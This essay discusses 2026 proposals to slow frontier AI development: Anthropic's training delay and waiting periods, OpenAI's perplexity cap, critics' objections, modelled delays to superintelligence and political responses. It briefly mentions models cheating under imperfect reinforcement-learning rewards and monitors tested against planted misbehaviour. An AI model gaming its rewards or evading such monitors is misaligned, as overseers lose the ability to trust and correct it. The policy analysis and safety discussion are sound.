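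Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic would have had to stop if its safeguards were inadequate. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company delayed training because it wanted better alignment and security than it had at the time. Nine months after dropping its promise to pause unilaterally, Anthropic did something close to what it had promised, but under conditions that it chose itself this time and can change in the future.

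### OpenAI's limit on prediction

The same day, OpenAI published a different proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would agree on a series of limits and show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

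Any such limit needs a number, and eight days earlier OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), had suggested perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. Suppose a model has to guess the next three words of a sentence, and it gives the correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse, 4, so the model was on average as unsure as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. A better model that gave each correct word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect model would have a perplexity of 1.

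Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which would be 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on a collection of OpenAI's own computer code. That is a perplexity of about 2.7, so the model was typically choosing between two or three possibilities for each fragment of code.

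Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree not to train a model below a certain perplexity until they reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. In a hypothetical example, they might stop at a loss of 0.5 until their monitors caught 99% of the misbehaviour that testers had planted. This is stricter in one respect than Amodei's waiting period, which always ends, because the companies would never pass the limit if their monitors never got that good. It is looser in another, because it relies on the companies to keep their word, whereas Amodei wants a law.

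Companies' models keep reaching the point where they answer nearly everything on ordinary tests correctly. Perplexity can still measure progress after that, because there is almost always room to predict text a little better. A cap on computing power, such as Yudkowsky's, has to be lowered as methods improve, whereas a cap on perplexity accounts for those improvements automatically. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thought this made a perplexity cap much better than a cap on computing power alone.

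Pachocki published the scores of 13 OpenAI models, although he knew they would help competitors. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times faster. Perplexity had been improving by 2% a year and is now improving at a rate of 14% a year. The faster trend covers less than a year, and models that had trained on more code would do better on OpenAI's code without being better at everything. Still, the trend is a second sign of acceleration, and it comes from a different company and a different kind of measurement than METR's estimate for Anthropic.

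### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the disclosure, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but argued that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Loss misses much of what makes a model capable because it measures only pretraining. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for solving problems and carrying out tasks. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Reinforcement learning accounted for much of the difference.

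In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project object that developers could game a perplexity limit, since someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so it could stay within the limit while being as dangerous as any other.

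Anthropic's most serious objection, as Lorica reports it, is that even companies acting in good faith would put more effort into reinforcement learning if they could not improve pretraining. Reinforcement learning has alignment problems of its own because imperfect rewards can teach a model to cheat. A cap on perplexity might therefore slow progress while shifting it towards riskier methods. Companies could also use the time to find better ways to train models, and capabilities might jump once the cap was lifted.

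In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate how fast progress would continue under a cap. He compared open-weight reasoning models of similar perplexity over time and found that their capabilities still improved 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same holds at the frontier, which he doesn't assume, a cap could slow progress by half at most, and probably by less once companies moved their effort elsewhere. Still, if METR is right that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled, halving it would bring back the pace of 2024 and 2025.

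Companies test their models on different texts and divide them into fragments of different sizes, so a loss of 0.6 at one company may not match 0.6 at another. If one model divides a text into 100 fragments and another divides it into 200, the same total uncertainty gives the second model half the loss per fragment. Altman and Brockman also want limits relative to people, but perplexity has no natural mark for human ability. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even small language models were better than people at guessing the next fragment of text, though those models were not superhuman in general. The companies would have to use other tests to decide which values were dangerous.

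Pachocki had acknowledged several of these problems, including the difficulty of comparing companies and the progress made outside pretraining, and had suggested combining perplexity with other measurements. Kaplan's objections are therefore strong reasons not to use perplexity alone, but nobody had proposed that as the final scheme. Larsen and colleagues similarly conclude that a perplexity limit would be better than nothing and could be one part of a good system. Each company also has an interest in which measure is chosen, since whichever company is furthest ahead on it would have to stop first.

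### How much time the measures buy

The AI Futures Project estimated what Anthropic's measures would achieve with a model of how AI research speeds itself up. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate the effect on the arrival of superintelligence, which they abbreviate to ASI:

| Measure | What it postpones | Delay | Estimate by |
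|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after each model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after each model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait after each model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-to-90-day wait after each model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
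| 60-to-90-day wait after each model | Automation of nearly all office work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |

The training delay slows progress so little because it affects one model while other research continues. Amodei expects smaller projects to recover some of the lost time. A waiting period slows progress more because it applies to every new model, so its effects add up. The slowdown is still smaller than one might expect because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

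All the estimates come from one model of a process that nobody has yet observed in full, so they don't confirm each other. Lifland thinks the figure for the training delay is a little too low and describes the uncertainty about the others as high. But the estimates would have to be too low by a large factor for Amodei's argument to hold as it stands. He wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and even the 60-day wait, which Anthropic has not adopted, would gain only about four months. By the count of lives used earlier, four extra months would be worthwhile if they lowered the risk of extinction by about a quarter of a percentage point.

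Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right. If Anthropic is three months ahead, a six-week delay halves its lead, but dangerous AI still arrives at about the same time because competitors keep going. This prisoner's dilemma, in which a company that slows down alone loses ground, is the best argument for Amodei's view that only a law will work.

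Counting only the days of delay also leaves out Anthropic's stated purpose, which was to gain time to protect the next model from theft and align it better. If 100 of the people it moved spend six weeks on that, they will do nearly 12 person-years of work. This may make that one model considerably safer even if it arrives only slightly later.

Critics who think the danger is extreme were unimpressed. In September Olle Häggström had compared the companies to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing down to 50. After reading the new essay, Häggström (2026) changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* and repeated that the driver needs to stop the car. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a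 slowdown lasting many years. Under his plan, if China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

Lifland and Amodei differ mainly over how long alignment will take. Amodei wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small", and said little in November about reaching an agreement with China. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, and America's lead over China is far shorter than the time he thinks they need. If he is right, a domestic law could not give researchers enough time without letting China catch up.

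### Who gains from a slower race

A reader on the forum LessWrong asked whether the training delay was safetywashing, since Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and might have planned to use its computers for reinforcement learning over those weeks anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose a deception after such a public statement. A third pointed to other sacrifices, such as moving researchers away from capabilities. Embedded evaluators could settle the question by checking whether the training run was ready in November and what the computers were used for instead.

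The timing invited suspicion. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei published the essay less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that the shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the news, after dipping below their initial price of $83 the week before. The rise suggests that investors did not expect the delay to cost much, though they may have liked something else in the essay, and one morning's trading is little evidence of anyone's motives.

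Experts and former government evaluators had told the Associated Press in September that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be trying to win public favour and set the terms of their own oversight. A slower race could also help the leading company directly. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead of a competitor and both slow to half speed. The gap between their models stays the same, but the competitor now needs six months to close it, so Anthropic sells the best product for twice as long. Anthropic loses this advantage if it slows down alone. Its own delay, though short, is therefore better evidence of sincerity than its call for everyone to slow down. OpenAI also asked for limits, though it has less of this motive if it is behind.

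The political communication scholar Dave Karpf accepted that Amodei means what he says, but argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026) that Amodei's worry comes second to business, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf thought Amodei's proposals all benefited Anthropic, because they would make competitors adopt what it already did. The departures of autumn 2026, when Coxon resigned and Bengio urged others to follow, reflected a similar sense that the companies' actions lagged behind their words.

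Karpf's best argument concerns the evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to the supervisors who sit inside banks. Karpf replied that those supervisors have influence because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines, while an evaluator whom Anthropic has invited can only write a report. He had also seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he argued that an evaluator at the next desk with the same skills and a fifth of the salary would eventually apply for one. If the company's own backers matched the salary, the evaluator would depend on them. He compared the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

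METR's conduct so far supports both sides. It published a finding that Anthropic had understated how fast its research was accelerating, which a captured evaluator would probably not have done. But Anthropic decided how much of the evidence the public could see. A law could address both of Karpf's complaints by having a public agency pay the evaluators and decide what to publish.

By November, Amodei was himself asking for compulsory evaluators. "No one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", he wrote, because a single company that stopped cooperating could endanger the public. That answers Karpf's charge that he wanted the industry to police itself, but leaves open who writes the rules. Karpf noted that the Federal Trade Commission could already do more to hold companies responsible for the harm their products cause, without waiting for a framework designed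 by one of those companies.

### The White House, Congress and the courts

The July signatories had asked the American government for help, but President Trump was not interested at first. The Associated Press reported on 14 September that he had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". His tone changed in October, when he announced a task force on superintelligence. In early November, according to Reuters, he told reporters that he did not mind guardrails so long as they did not leave the country far behind China. But on 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation".

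The administration took some smaller steps. Amodei credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, and with an accord that recommends embedded evaluators across the industry. Both steps fit the July request fairly well, but they don't limit how fast anyone can develop AI.

A law may be more likely from January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, has promised comprehensive legislation on AI. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that Trump would veto anything Congress passed. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which would require many Republican votes. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might vote to override because they had seen in the midterm elections how unhappy voters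 were about AI.

On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, Claims Journal reported. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, citing California's laws against unfair business practices and the company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

The suit shows that a company that says its product may kill everyone gives its opponents evidence to use against it. The theory that such warnings are advertising does not account for this risk. The companies can answer that a warning about the whole industry does not prove that any particular product is unlawful, and that they have openly asked for regulation. But if the court gives the warnings much weight, executives will have a reason to stop issuing them, even if they still believe them.
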